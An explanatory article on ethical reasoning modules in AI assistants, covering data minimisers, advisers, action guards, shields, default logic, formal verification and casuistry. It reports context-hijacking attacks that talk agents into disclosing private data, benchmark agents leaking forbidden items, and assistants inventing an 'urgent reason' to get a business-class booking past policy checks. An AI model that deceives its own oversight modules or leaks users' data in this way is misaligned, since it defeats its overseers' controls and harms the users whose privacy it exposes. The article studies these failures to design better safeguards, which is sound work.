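# Rule-based and case-based ethical reasoning modules in AI assistants: what they can and cannot constrain

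## What an ethical reasoning module is and where it sits in an assistant

In an AI assistant, an ethical reasoning module is a part that judges whether an action is morally acceptable. Some modules apply rules that people wrote in advance. Others compare the situation with cases that people have already judged, and some do both. The subject belongs to machine ethics, the branch of AI research that tries to automate moral reasoning. It matters more in practice now that assistants send messages and change records for their users as well as answering questions.

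*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces its study of agents that operate a user's applications with an employee's request to "draft a status update for my manager". An assistant given this request might open the employee's calendar for the week and find, on Tuesday, a project review at nine, an appointment at an oncology clinic at eleven and a call with a supplier at two. The review and the call belong in the update. The appointment is listed in the same format, and it may even be useful, because it explains why a document due on Tuesday arrived on Wednesday. The assistant could leave it out, write that the employee was away until the afternoon, or name the clinic. The employee said nothing about privacy, but the assistant's choice determines what the employer learns about the employee's health.

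That makes the choice a moral one in the sense used by Slavkovik (2022) in *Automating Moral Reasoning*. An ordinary decision takes account only of the deciding agent's own objectives, preferences and constraints, while a moral decision also takes account of other people's. If the assistant's objective is a complete update, the outside interests include the employee's wish for discretion and the manager's interest in an honest account of the delay. The assistant has to notice these interests before it can weigh them. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) likewise holds that human advisers and autonomous agents must identify which features of a situation are morally significant before they can judge it. An assistant that handles the clinic visit as just another calendar entry will not consider whether to disclose it.

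### The assistant and its parts

A current assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Surrounding software gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a calendar search or a mail function. The model writes a call to one of these tools, and the software runs the call and returns the result as text. This cycle repeats until the task is finished. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in two steps. The agent updates its internal state *b* with each new observation, then chooses an action *a* by a policy π, so that *a* = π(*b*). For a language model, the state includes the conversation so far and the tool results.

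The reach of these tools grew quickly in 2026. In July, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, which connects to email, calendars, files and workplace chat (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). It can turn new chat messages into updated documents and share the changes with a team while the user is away. Google describes its Gemini assistant as an orchestrator that works across Gmail, Docs, Drive and Chat (*Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace*, 2026). OpenAI also has always-on agents, called dots, that look for ways to help before the user asks. It extended them to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026 (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

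Such assistants also pass work to other agents. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) traces a simple trip booking in which the user's name and dates reach a travel agent's software, a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only the first point of contact.

The core model is the part of the assistant that pursues the user's task, today usually the language model. A rule-based module decides by applying general norms, such as a norm that an assistant must not pass health information to an employer without the employee's consent. Many such norms are default rules, which hold unless a stronger reason overrides them. For example, the rule on health information does not hold when a colleague is calling an ambulance and needs to know about an allergy.

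A case-based module uses precedents, which are past cases recorded with their facts and decisions, to help decide new ones. Suppose the employee deleted a dental appointment from a draft to the same manager last month. The module can use that deletion as a precedent, but it then has to establish whether an oncology visit resembles a dental one in the respects that mattered to that decision. Besides rule-based and case-based systems, *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), also lists systems that weigh consequences and systems that model virtues.

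A constraint is a limit on which actions an assistant can carry out, whatever its aims. Constraints and moral reasoning can exist without each other. If the employee lets the assistant read the calendar but not send mail, that is a constraint, and it takes effect without any reasoning. Conversely, a module may reach an excellent verdict about the clinic appointment that no other component has to follow.

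### Four places to put moral evaluation

A designer can place moral evaluation before the user's data reach the core model, beside the model as an adviser, inside it through training, or after it as a check on proposed actions. However good the rules or precedents are, this placement determines what information the evaluation can use and what it can prevent.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) places the evaluation before any exchange with an outside party. One language model, the data minimiser, receives the user's personal data and the user's own description of the task, and selects the items that the task needs. A second language model deals with the outside party and has only that selection. The design defends against an attack called context hijacking, in which the outside party invents circumstances that would make disclosure seem right. In one example, a restaurant's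 booking system announces an alien invasion and requests the user's data to save the Earth. A single hijacking message reduced the share of private data protected by an agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra from 94% to 45%. With the minimiser in place, the share was 97%. The models are old and the user profiles were synthetic, but the mechanism does not depend on either, because the second model cannot disclose data it never received.

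In exchange for this protection, the minimiser cannot take account of anything that happens later. It works from the task as the user first stated it, so any change of context has to go back to the user. If it removes the clinic entry altogether, the core model may wrongly tell the manager that the employee was free at eleven on Tuesday. The minimiser also cannot stop the core model from misreporting the remaining data or sending it to the wrong person.

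An adviser beside the core model receives a description of the situation and returns a recommendation. The best-known design is *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes its procedure. Real stakeholders cannot debate every decision in real time, so software avatars represent them, each with a symbolic model of one stakeholder's norms. The adviser first examines how the avatars' arguments affect one another, which may be enough to resolve the conflict. If it is not, the adviser combines the stakeholders' norms and reasons from them together. It applies a rule about whose view takes precedence in that context only if both methods fail.

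In the calendar example, the employee's avatar might argue that health matters should stay private, and the manager's avatar might argue that a delay needs a reason. "Away on Tuesday until two" satisfies both, so neither argument has to be ranked above the other. An adviser of this kind can explain its recommendation by laying out the arguments behind it, but it depends on the rest of the system. It receives only the facts that other components send, so if the core model consults it only about apparent dilemmas, it may never receive the clinic entry. It also can't stop an action unless another component treats its advice as binding.

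Training puts moral evaluation inside the core model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, uses written principles in training. A trained disposition can draw on more information than a module placed anywhere else, because it operates on all of the core model's input and shapes each sentence as the model writes it. It can prevent a disclosure only by leading the model not to write it.

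Jahn and colleagues think it is a mistake to rely on the trained policy for moral limits. In what they call the flattening problem, a single policy π combines the pursuit of the task with the moral limits on it. As a result, nobody can see the reasons for a decision, the people it affects have nothing specific to contest, and nobody can verify the moral part without verifying the whole policy. They also expect limits that exist only implicitly in a trained network to fail in unfamiliar situations.

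Goel and Gurevych's results support part of this complaint. They gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks in which the available data included both items to share and items to withhold. On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 96.6% of tasks but leaked in 98.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in only 13.7% and included the required items in 81.2%. The test used tasks selected because they had made other agents leak, so the percentages are useful for ranking the agents but not for predicting how often leaks happen in daily use. Still, the gap between the two models suggests that the core model itself can provide considerable restraint, and that a buyer cannot infer this restraint from a model's competence. Opacity is not unique to the core model, since the minimiser in AirGapAgent is also a language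 model and its selections are just as hard to audit.

A guard checks each action that the core model proposes and blocks those that the module forbids. This check is difficult because moral norms concern kinds of action, while an assistant produces particular ones. Jahn and colleagues observe that people have reasons to respect privacy but no reason as such to produce one sequence of words over another. Someone or something must therefore decide whether, for example, a particular email to a manager respects privacy. In their running example, a therapy assistant has permission to report a patient's risk of self-harm and proposes to dial a number. The guard may block the call if the number does not belong to an emergency service.

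Some commercial products already include guards. In ChatGPT Work, a feature named auto-review uses OpenAI's most advanced models to examine important actions before they happen, partly to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before dots act, alongside rules that users write. Kochar and colleagues report that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions in place of the user.

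Because a guard comes last, it can check the exact wording and recipient, which a minimiser cannot. The designer decides what background information the guard receives. A guard that receives the email but not the calendar might approve "round three went fine", even though the manager may understand the remark. A guard that covers only email will also miss disclosures made when the assistant hands data to another agent, as in the trip booking. Nor can a guard prevent a wrong that consists in doing nothing, because there is no proposed action to block.

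These placements can be combined, as in the GRACE architecture of Jahn and colleagues. Its moral module takes an observation *o* and derives the set Φ of permitted kinds of action. The core model receives Φ, optionally with the reasons behind it, and proposes an action within those limits. The guard then checks the proposal against Φ. The moral module can also do the minimiser's job of hiding parts of the observation from the core model. GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations so far, but there are no measurements yet of how much the moral guidance reduces task performance.

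### Advising, limiting and judging

Writers on machine ethics use similar words for three different jobs: advising a person, limiting what an assistant does, and having the assistant make its own ethical judgments. A system can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Zhong and colleagues note that the field's goals include distinguishing ethical from unethical conduct, choosing the most ethical option, and advising on human decisions.

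Philosophers have mostly discussed the advising job. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) defines an artificial ethics assistant as an AI system designed and used to improve human moral thinking. Its example is Flora, who no longer knows what to order at a restaurant after a conversation about climate change and animal welfare. An assistant could help her in advance by finding patterns in her past judgements and pointing out where her conduct departs from her values. At the restaurant, it could supply missing facts, present arguments for each dish, or warn her that she is too tired to decide well. In each case, the measure of success is Flora's own values.

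O'Neill and colleagues identify three problems with such help. The system needs sensitive data about a person's moral views, outside parties will inevitably influence it, and it may lead users to adopt beliefs without adequate reasons. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which evaluates language models in this role, notes that it is unclear who is qualified to improve other people's moral faculties, an older problem that also applies to human teachers.

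A module can limit what an assistant does without anyone having to become more moral. The standard may come from the user, an employer, the company that runs the assistant or the law, and the limit applies even if the user disagrees with it. An assistant that makes its own moral judgments and acts on them raises the separate question of whether it is a moral agent and, if so, what kind.

In the calendar example, an assistant that advises would point out the clinic appointment and let the employee decide whether to mention it. An assistant under a limit could not send the manager any email containing health information. An assistant that judges for itself might write "away until two" without asking, and the employee might never learn that it had made a decision.

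Product design makes these jobs hard to tell apart. A prompt that displays only "Send this email to your manager?" limits the assistant, since nothing goes out without approval. But it gives no advice, because it does not point to the line about the clinic. Users may not know which arrangement applies to them. When Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products in October 2026, only 40% of the settings and actions they found had a documented default state.

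### The origins of machine ethics

The idea of giving machines explicit ethical principles is older than any of these products. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop called for a theory and practice of machine ethics in 1987, and by 1999 Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley were building systems on cases that experts had judged. A field formed over the next decade. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson set out its theoretical foundations at a workshop in 2004, and its researchers first met as a group at a symposium in autumn 2005. In 2007 the Andersons showed that a program could, within a narrow domain, extract an ethical principle from examples of ethical judgements and then follow it. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a book on the field, in 2009. Other researchers started from general principles. Zhong and colleagues count Jean-Gabriel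 Ganascia's 2007 work among the early attempts to model Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will as universal law.

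## Rule-based modules: how they decide and what they can guarantee

Before a program can apply Kant's imperative or an office privacy rule, someone has to translate it into symbols for what an agent must, may and must not do. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, provides these symbols and needs only one basic operator, O. O(p) means that p is obligatory, and O(¬p), where ¬ stands for "not", means that p is prohibited. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, distinguish two strengths of permission. An action is weakly permitted when the program cannot derive a prohibition on it, written ¬O(¬p), and strongly permitted when a rule expressly allows it as an exception to a prohibition.

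The difference matters when no rule covers a case. Suppose an assistant's rules forbid it to send health information to an employer but don't mention travel agents. The assistant then has weak permission to pass a wheelchair request to a travel agent's software, only because nobody thought of travel agents. A guard that accepts weak permission lets the message through, while one that requires strong permission blocks it.

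Neufeld and colleagues add constitutive norms, which have the form "x counts as y", to connect norms about kinds of action with particular actions. In the calendar example, naming an oncology clinic would count as disclosing health information. Their logic also handles contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect only after a violation. An assistant that has wrongly told the manager about the clinic might then be obliged to tell the employee it did so.

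### Default rules and their order

Default rules need their own logic because in classical logic a universal rule with an exception is false. Default logic lets a program draw a conclusion from a rule and withdraw that conclusion when a stronger rule applies. The philosopher John Horty argues in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* that reasons for action work the same way.

Horty's theories have three parts, ⟨W, D, <⟩. W contains the facts. D contains the default rules, each with a premise X and a conclusion Y, written X → Y. The symbol < orders the defaults by strength, and δ1 < δ2 means δ2 is stronger. The ordering can come from specificity (a rule about penguins takes priority over a rule about birds), authority, the reliability of a source or further reasoning.

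Horty tests each possible selection of defaults, which he calls a scenario, to find out which conclusions follow. A default is triggered if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario. It is conflicted if those facts and conclusions imply the opposite of its conclusion. It is defeated if a stronger triggered default supports the opposite conclusion. A default is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario passes the test if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. Horty adds a condition against rules that support only themselves, such as A → A, but it does not affect the discussion below.

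Now suppose the employee types "tell my manager why I was away on Tuesday". Let h mean that the reason for the absence is health information, r that the employee wants the manager to know about the clinic visit, and t that the assistant tells the manager about it. The facts are {h, r}, and there are two defaults:

- δ1: h → ¬t (the assistant does not give health information to the employer)
- δ2: r → t (the assistant does what the user wants)

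This gives four scenarios: the empty one, {δ1}, {δ2} and {δ1, δ2}. If the privacy rule is stronger (δ2 < δ1), only {δ1} passes, so the verdict is ¬t and the assistant does not mention the clinic. The empty scenario fails because δ1 is binding relative to it but missing from it. {δ2} fails because δ1 defeats δ2. {δ1, δ2} fails because it implies both t and ¬t, so both defaults are conflicted. With the opposite order, δ1 < δ2, only {δ2} passes the same tests, and the assistant names the clinic.

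If nobody has ranked the rules, {δ1} and {δ2} both pass. Horty considers three responses: picking one outcome arbitrarily, giving some weight to every conclusion that appears in at least one outcome, and accepting only the conclusions that appear in all of them. The last is the most popular, and here it supports neither t nor ¬t. The assistant still has to act, and a guard that blocks only forbidden actions would allow the email because no conclusion against disclosure follows.

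Suppose instead that the employee wants the manager to have some explanation, but not necessarily one that mentions the clinic. Let g stand for that wish and e for giving an explanation, and add a default δ3: g → e. The facts are now {h, g}. Since r is no longer among them, δ2 is not triggered, and the only scenario that passes is {δ1, δ3}. The assistant might write "away until two for an appointment". The ranking has no effect because the two triggered rules do not conflict.

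The request might also count as consent. A rule that protects health information exists largely for the person the information is about, who can presumably waive the rule. Horty represents this with an exclusionary default, which removes another rule from consideration instead of outweighing it. Here that default would be δ4: r → Out(δ1). With the facts {h, r}, the only scenario that passes is {δ2, δ4}, so the assistant names the clinic even if its designers ranked privacy first.

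| How the module encodes the request | Privacy ranked higher | User's wishes ranked higher | No ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee wants the clinic visit mentioned | Withhold | Disclose | Two conflicting outcomes |
| The employee wants some explanation given | Explain without naming the clinic | Explain without naming the clinic | Explain without naming the clinic |
| The employee wants the visit mentioned, and this counts as consent | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |

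The employee's nine words fit every row, and the order of the two rules decides the outcome only in the first. In a current assistant, a language model usually determines which row applies when it turns the sentence into r or g, before the rules are applied. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) argues that applying even "Thou shalt not kill" requires someone to know the relevant facts. In the paper's scheme, an ethical principle yields a test proposition for each planned action, and the plan is ethical only if that proposition is true.

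Excluding a default is different from giving it a very low rank. In one of Horty's examples, a captain orders an action, a major forbids it, and a colonel orders the soldiers to ignore the major. The major's order drops out, but the captain's weaker order still stands. Horty also proposes in *Reasons as Defaults* that priorities can themselves be conclusions drawn from defaults. For example, a module could have a default that privacy outranks the user's wishes when the recipient is an employer, and a stronger default that reverses this priority once the user has approved the exact wording.

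Conflicts between norms can also be settled by weighting the norms instead of ranking them. Because full compliance may be impossible, *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) gives each norm a weight and has the agent choose the decision with the smallest weighted sum of violations. Several minor norms can then outweigh a major one, which a strict ranking rules out. But Neufeld et al. (2026) warn that an agent that learns under a strict ranking may ignore everything except the top norm.

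### Governors, supervisors and shields

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that the field generally credits its first implementation to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech. In 2009 they described an ethical governor for autonomous weapons, a separate module that intercepts proposed actions involving lethal force. The governor collects information about the situation in logical form and checks it against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes any action that would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet. If an action passes, a further stage looks for the way to carry it out with the least collateral damage.

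The designers assumed that the system could identify targets accurately, and in their case studies they supplied the identifications as part of the scenario. The trials therefore tested the system's reasoning but not the perception it needs. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs also describes Arkin's proposal for overriding the governor, in which an operator enters credentials that the system keeps for later review.

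Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, adapted the design to a very different setting, conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Patients may lose control of their facial muscles, and caregivers can then misread a blank face as a lack of feeling. The proposed robot monitors the conversation and steps in when someone's dignity is at risk. Because the robot has to choose among several interventions, Shim and Arkin replaced the governor's constraints with if-then rules, each linked to a response.

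Four of the rules prohibit yelling, foul language, interrupting and long silence by the patient. The other two require that the patient stay until the session ends and that everyone be safe. The robot uses sensor data to determine whether a rule applies. To detect yelling, for example, it measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes and then checks whether the voice stays above that level by a set margin for a set time. If several rules apply at once, the robot follows a priority order set by an expert and chooses at random between rules of equal rank.

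An occupational therapy expert reviewed the rules, put safety first, and asked for interventions that did not blame the patient. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes a later evaluation in which people aged 60 or over watched videos of simulated sessions and gave their views in interviews. This is evidence about whether the responses seem appropriate, but it does not establish how often the robot would be right in a real session, where the same seat sensor reading could come from a distressed patient walking out or from one going to the toilet.

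Both governors contain rules that people wrote for one setting. The normative supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues is more general because its rules sit in a separate norm base that users can replace without retraining the agent. The researchers tested it on an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man by trial and error. Pac-Man earns points by eating "scared" ghosts, and they added a norm against eating them.

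At each step the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and the available moves. It generates the constitutive norms that hold at that moment, for example that moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach to the north. A theorem prover then derives which moves the norms forbid, the supervisor removes them, and the agent picks the one it ranks highest from the rest. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by the number of rules it satisfies minus the number it breaks, and offers the agent the highest-scoring move. The score weights grave and trivial violations equally, which is harmless in Pac-Man but would be harmful in an office.

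Across 1,000 games, the unsupervised agent ate each of the two ghosts an average of 0.87 times per game. With the supervisor, the averages fell to 0.023 and 0.020, while the share of games won stayed at about 91%. The average score dropped from 1,608 to 1,210, mostly because ghosts are worth many points. Some violations remained because Pac-Man can end up trapped between two ghosts or in a corner, with no permitted move left. The mistake that leads there happens several moves earlier, when every available move still seems harmless.

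One response is to bring the norms into training, so that the agent learns to avoid such traps. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor to assign penalties during learning instead of filtering moves afterwards, which gives up some of the convenience of a separate module. The normative restraining bolt, a related technique from the same line of research, required retraining whenever the norms changed and could not guarantee the fewest possible violations, according to AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025). The technique's successor treats each norm as a separate learning objective.

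For a standard shield, engineers write a specification in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events, and a program computes in advance which actions would make violating it unavoidable. Neufeld and colleagues prefer deontic logic because temporal logic does not properly handle duties that arise from violations. Shields have still proved well suited to assistants that follow procedures.

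*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a company's travel manual. The assistant must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight for a journey under 500 km, and must eventually make the booking. In temporal logic, the second rule is G(distance_small → G ¬booked_flight), where G means "from now on, always". Language models translate the manual into such formulas. A program then turns the formulas into a game between the assistant and its environment, and marks the steps after which the assistant can no longer comply. A separate solver checks details such as the class of ticket. At run time, a shield blocks bad steps and suggests useful ones. In tests on eight domains, small open-weight models with the shield complied better than proprietary models without it.

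Some shields are simpler. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles a written policy into rules that check each tool call in microseconds, without calling a language model at run time. The paper tests these rules on a benchmark in which an assistant serves simulated customers. Among calls that changed a record, the share that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop. Task success did not fall, and for the airline it became more consistent across repeated trials.

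The baseline figure depends partly on how one reads the airline's policy, which requires customers to confirm changes. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the share of the unguarded assistant's calls that violated the policy falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, even though its behaviour is the same.

The main alternative is to have a second language model read the conversation and judge each action against the policy. This checker can interpret plain language, which fixed rules cannot, but it offers weaker assurance. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes one such checker as a probabilistic safeguard that "raises but does not guarantee policy adherence". When Yu and colleagues rebuilt that checker, it lengthened their simulations by 74% on average.

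### What formal verification proves

Engineers can prove, not just test, that a module made of explicit rules behaves as specified. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes such a module as a function that takes a situation, an "ethical encoding" and the available actions, and returns the actions it recommends or allows. The encoding contains the rules or values, and in theory the stakeholders approve it. Dennis says that what remains to be proved is that the module always chooses the least bad option according to its own encoding.

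The clearest example is ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that reasons about ethics only when normal procedures fail. ETHAN ranks ethical concerns by seriousness. To compare two plans, it ignores the concerns that both violate and chooses the plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious. If the worst remaining violations are equally serious, it chooses the plan with fewer violations. In one scenario, ETHAN turns left because that would damage the aircraft and airport equipment, whereas turning right would damage the aircraft and endanger people, and continuing would risk a collision with a manned aircraft.

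Dennis and colleagues verified this behaviour with model checking, which, if run to completion, covers every combination of inputs in a model of the system. They ran the agent against all combinations of violated concerns and confirmed that it always selected the least unethical plan. In another check, they varied which plans were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in. This coverage is a considerable advantage for a module that has to handle rare emergencies, because a test suite can miss the one combination that matters.

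Verification still proves only a conditional result. According to Dennis, a typical result is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. This does not establish that the agent's beliefs are true or that the brakes work. The proof also takes the ranking of concerns as given, so a module with an unethical ranking could pass the same check.

In a language-model assistant, the guarantee also depends on how the model interprets data. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates code to enforce a safety policy, formally checks that code against a specification before use, and reports attack rates close to zero on several benchmarks. But as Yu and colleagues point out, a language model still has to map the assistant's data onto the policy's terms at each check, and the proof does not cover that mapping. A proof about the formal rules also does not show that they match the written policy.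 Anand and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, in which one model translates the manual and another writes test cases to expose mistakes. Agreement between the two models is evidence of a good translation, but it does not rule out an error that both share.

Translation errors are common enough to matter. In the raw output of Yu and colleagues' compiler, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Their compiler now tests candidate rules for this and similar defects, and it kept ten of the 79 candidates for the airline. Without the tests, most of the rules in both the airline's and the shop's sets would not have worked. Such tests can establish that a rule is usable, but a person must still judge whether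 it matches the policy's intended meaning.

### Where the guarantee stops

A module with perfect rules gives a wrong verdict if it receives a wrong description of the world. Briggs illustrates this with a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The operator tells the robot that its sensor is broken and that the red tower in front of it is really green, and the robot drives into the tower. Making the robot trust its own sensors does not solve the problem, because the operator can falsely claim that the tower was a gift from its owner. If the robot stops believing anyone who has given a forbidden order, it becomes useless to a person who merely forgot which tower was which.

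Language-model assistants can also mislead their own modules. In the travel experiments, Anand and colleagues observed assistants that invented an "urgent reason" to book business class. To address this problem, Yu and colleagues' module accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. In the clinic appointment example, an assistant could not then establish the employee's consent just by asserting it. Briggs instead has the robot check with its operator. Answering "But if I go straight, I will knock down the red tower" gives a forgetful operator a chance to correct the order. Asking works well when the user is honest and the module detects something to ask about.

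A rule-based module may not notice that an action breaks a rule, because one action can fall under many descriptions. Briggs's robot refuses to knock down the red tower on command. But when told to turn towards the tower and then go straight, the robot obeys and destroys the tower, since no rule connects driving forward with the tower's collapse. The programmer can add that rule, but the red tower may also stand behind another one, or topple when its neighbour falls. A robot that tried to derive every consequence of every movement would never finish. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action are relevant without going through all of them.

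For an office assistant, the equivalent of "go straight" might be sharing a calendar, forwarding a parking receipt from the hospital, or naming a file. A guard could use default-deny, blocking every action that no rule expressly permits. An unfamiliar description then leads to a refusal instead of a disclosure. This is the best available protection against descriptions that nobody foresaw, and it suits choices with limited options, such as which tool to use or whom to contact.

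It suits free text much less, because nearly every sentence an assistant writes is new and nobody can list the permitted ones in advance. A designer could still require messages to a manager to follow a template such as "away from eleven until two". Yu and colleagues' rules govern only tool calls, not what an assistant may say. Rules can also block too much. During development, one of their rules blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in runs where the assistant had completed its task properly. Yu and colleagues found the problem by replaying old transcripts, a test that takes little effort and that any operator of such a module could run before switching it on.

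Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. An assistant might tell the manager on Monday that the employee will be away on Tuesday mornings, submit a claim for parking near a cancer centre on Wednesday, and ask about long-term leave on Friday. A guard that checks each message alone could approve all three. The natural remedy is to use history-dependent shields, which take earlier steps into account. In the travel example, the shield keeps a separate record for each route, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not allow the assistant to book Toronto to Montreal. This works for sequences that someone has specified, but it is much harder to specify every set of facts from which a colleague could guess a diagnosis. The record may also not include messages that other agents send.

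Omissions need a different remedy because there is no action to block. Anand and colleagues observed that some assistants never booked anything, so their shield keeps a list of open duties and does not let the assistant declare the task finished until none remain. Dennis and Fisher found that most earlier systems could only veto or rank proposals. An exception was a robot from Alan Winfield's laboratory in Bristol, which simulated where people were heading and left its own task to intercept someone walking into danger.

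Even a module that looks for useful actions can miss them if it evaluates each action separately. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that would not evacuate its residents. In its encoding, turning on the lights scores −1, people leaving the house scores −1, and people being safe scores 10. Being able to see scores 2 or 0, depending on the context. Suppose there is a fire at night, in a context where being able to see scores 0. The module rejects turning on the lights because the total score of an action's consequences must be positive. Evacuating in the dark fails because people cannot see their way out. Doing both would score 8. Dennis lists reasoning over sequences of actions among the open problems.

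Finally, an agent may meet situations that its designers did not anticipate when they wrote its rules. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) argues that verification before deployment is insufficient for agents that learn, and for systems that other agents can join at any time, because nobody can predict all the events they will meet. Costantini proposes continuing to check the agent while it runs. A designer specifies properties that should hold over certain periods and repairs to make if they fail, which can include replacing part of the agent. An agent may also learn a rule that overrides behaviour its designers built in.

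Revisable rules are a good answer to changing circumstances, but a proof about the old rules may not hold for the new ones, so each revision needs a fresh check. If the agent revises its own rules, the people who approved the original encoding may no longer know which rules are in force. It seems safer to let an agent propose changes and have a person approve them. Escalation to a person also helps with unforeseen cases, provided the module can recognise them. In Horty's terms, two conflicting outcomes with no ranking between them would be a clear signal, but there is no such signal when a rule applies without conflict to a situation nobody imagined when writing it.

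### Logical and computational limits

Applying a fixed set of rules takes little computing time. In the logic that Neufeld and colleagues use, the time needed to draw all the conclusions grows at most in proportion to the size of the rule set, and finding the lesser evil takes at most a little longer. Larger rule sets should therefore remain practical.

More expressive rule languages can require more computation. In general propositional default logic, deciding whether a conclusion belongs to at least one outcome is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in all cases would require P to equal NP, which is an open question. Some rule sets produce no outcome. Horty gives an example with two defaults, one that always supports A and a stronger one that infers ¬A from A. Building a shield from a temporal-logic specification can take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and this lower bound does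 not depend on any unproved assumption. Anand and colleagues reduce this work by building the shield once for each manual and reusing it for every task. In model checking, the number of situations to examine can also grow too large for any computer, a problem Costantini calls state explosion.

Other questions can't be solved by any general method, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A module that had to judge whether running an arbitrary program would ever cause harm would face the same obstacle. In 2014 Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler used Turing's result to construct a variant of the trolley problem in which one of two choices is clearly better, but no algorithm can always identify it. They admitted that the situation was artificial.

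In 2025 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. This rules out a small, fast filter that works for every model. The proof uses specially constructed models and prompts, so it doesn't show how often a particular filter will fail.

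A module can still do a narrow job well despite these results. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, but a module can easily check whether an email to a manager matches an approved template. It can also refuse, or pass to a person, whatever it cannot settle within a time limit. The assistant then gives up some useful actions, and the designer has to decide how many refusals and interruptions users will accept.

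## Case-based modules: deciding by comparison with settled cases

Casuistry is the practice of settling a new moral problem by comparing it with earlier cases that people agree on. Lawyers argue from decided cases in a similar way, and medical ethicists revived the practice in the 1980s. Casuistry appeals to designers of ethical reasoning modules because people can often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on a rule that covers it. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) points out that abstract principles do not lend themselves to formal deduction. A program that has the principle "engineers must protect public safety" still has to work out which facts amount to endangering the public.

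McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, summarise a casuist procedure by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. In the case of the employee's clinic appointment, the reasoner would first identify the relevant principles and duties, such as respect for privacy and honesty towards the manager. The reasoner would then list the options (name the clinic, give a vague explanation or say nothing) and the factors that distinguish cases of this type. Each option is then matched with a paradigm, a real or invented case in which that option would clearly be justified. For example, naming the clinic would be justified if the employee had asked for it, and saying nothing would be if the absence had affected nobody. Finally, the reasoner determines which paradigm the actual case most resembles.

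Moral particularists make the stronger claim that no finite set of rules captures morality, because the same fact can count against an action in one situation and for it in another. If an appointment is medical, that is normally a reason not to mention it at work, but it is a reason to mention it to a company nurse who is arranging lighter duties. A defender of rules can add an exception for the nurse, but a particularist will answer that the exceptions never end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Reasoning* describes the view that moral considerations resist codification as prominent.

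Casuistry does not depend on particularism, since Strong's procedure starts from principles. A program could hardly be fully particularist anyway, because to compare two situations it needs a general account of which similarities matter, and somebody has to supply that account.

### Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas

Truth-Teller, which McLaren and Ashley built at the University of Pittsburgh, compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In the first dilemma of their main example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In the second, Terry, a little league coach, discovers halfway through the season that the team's star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore this.

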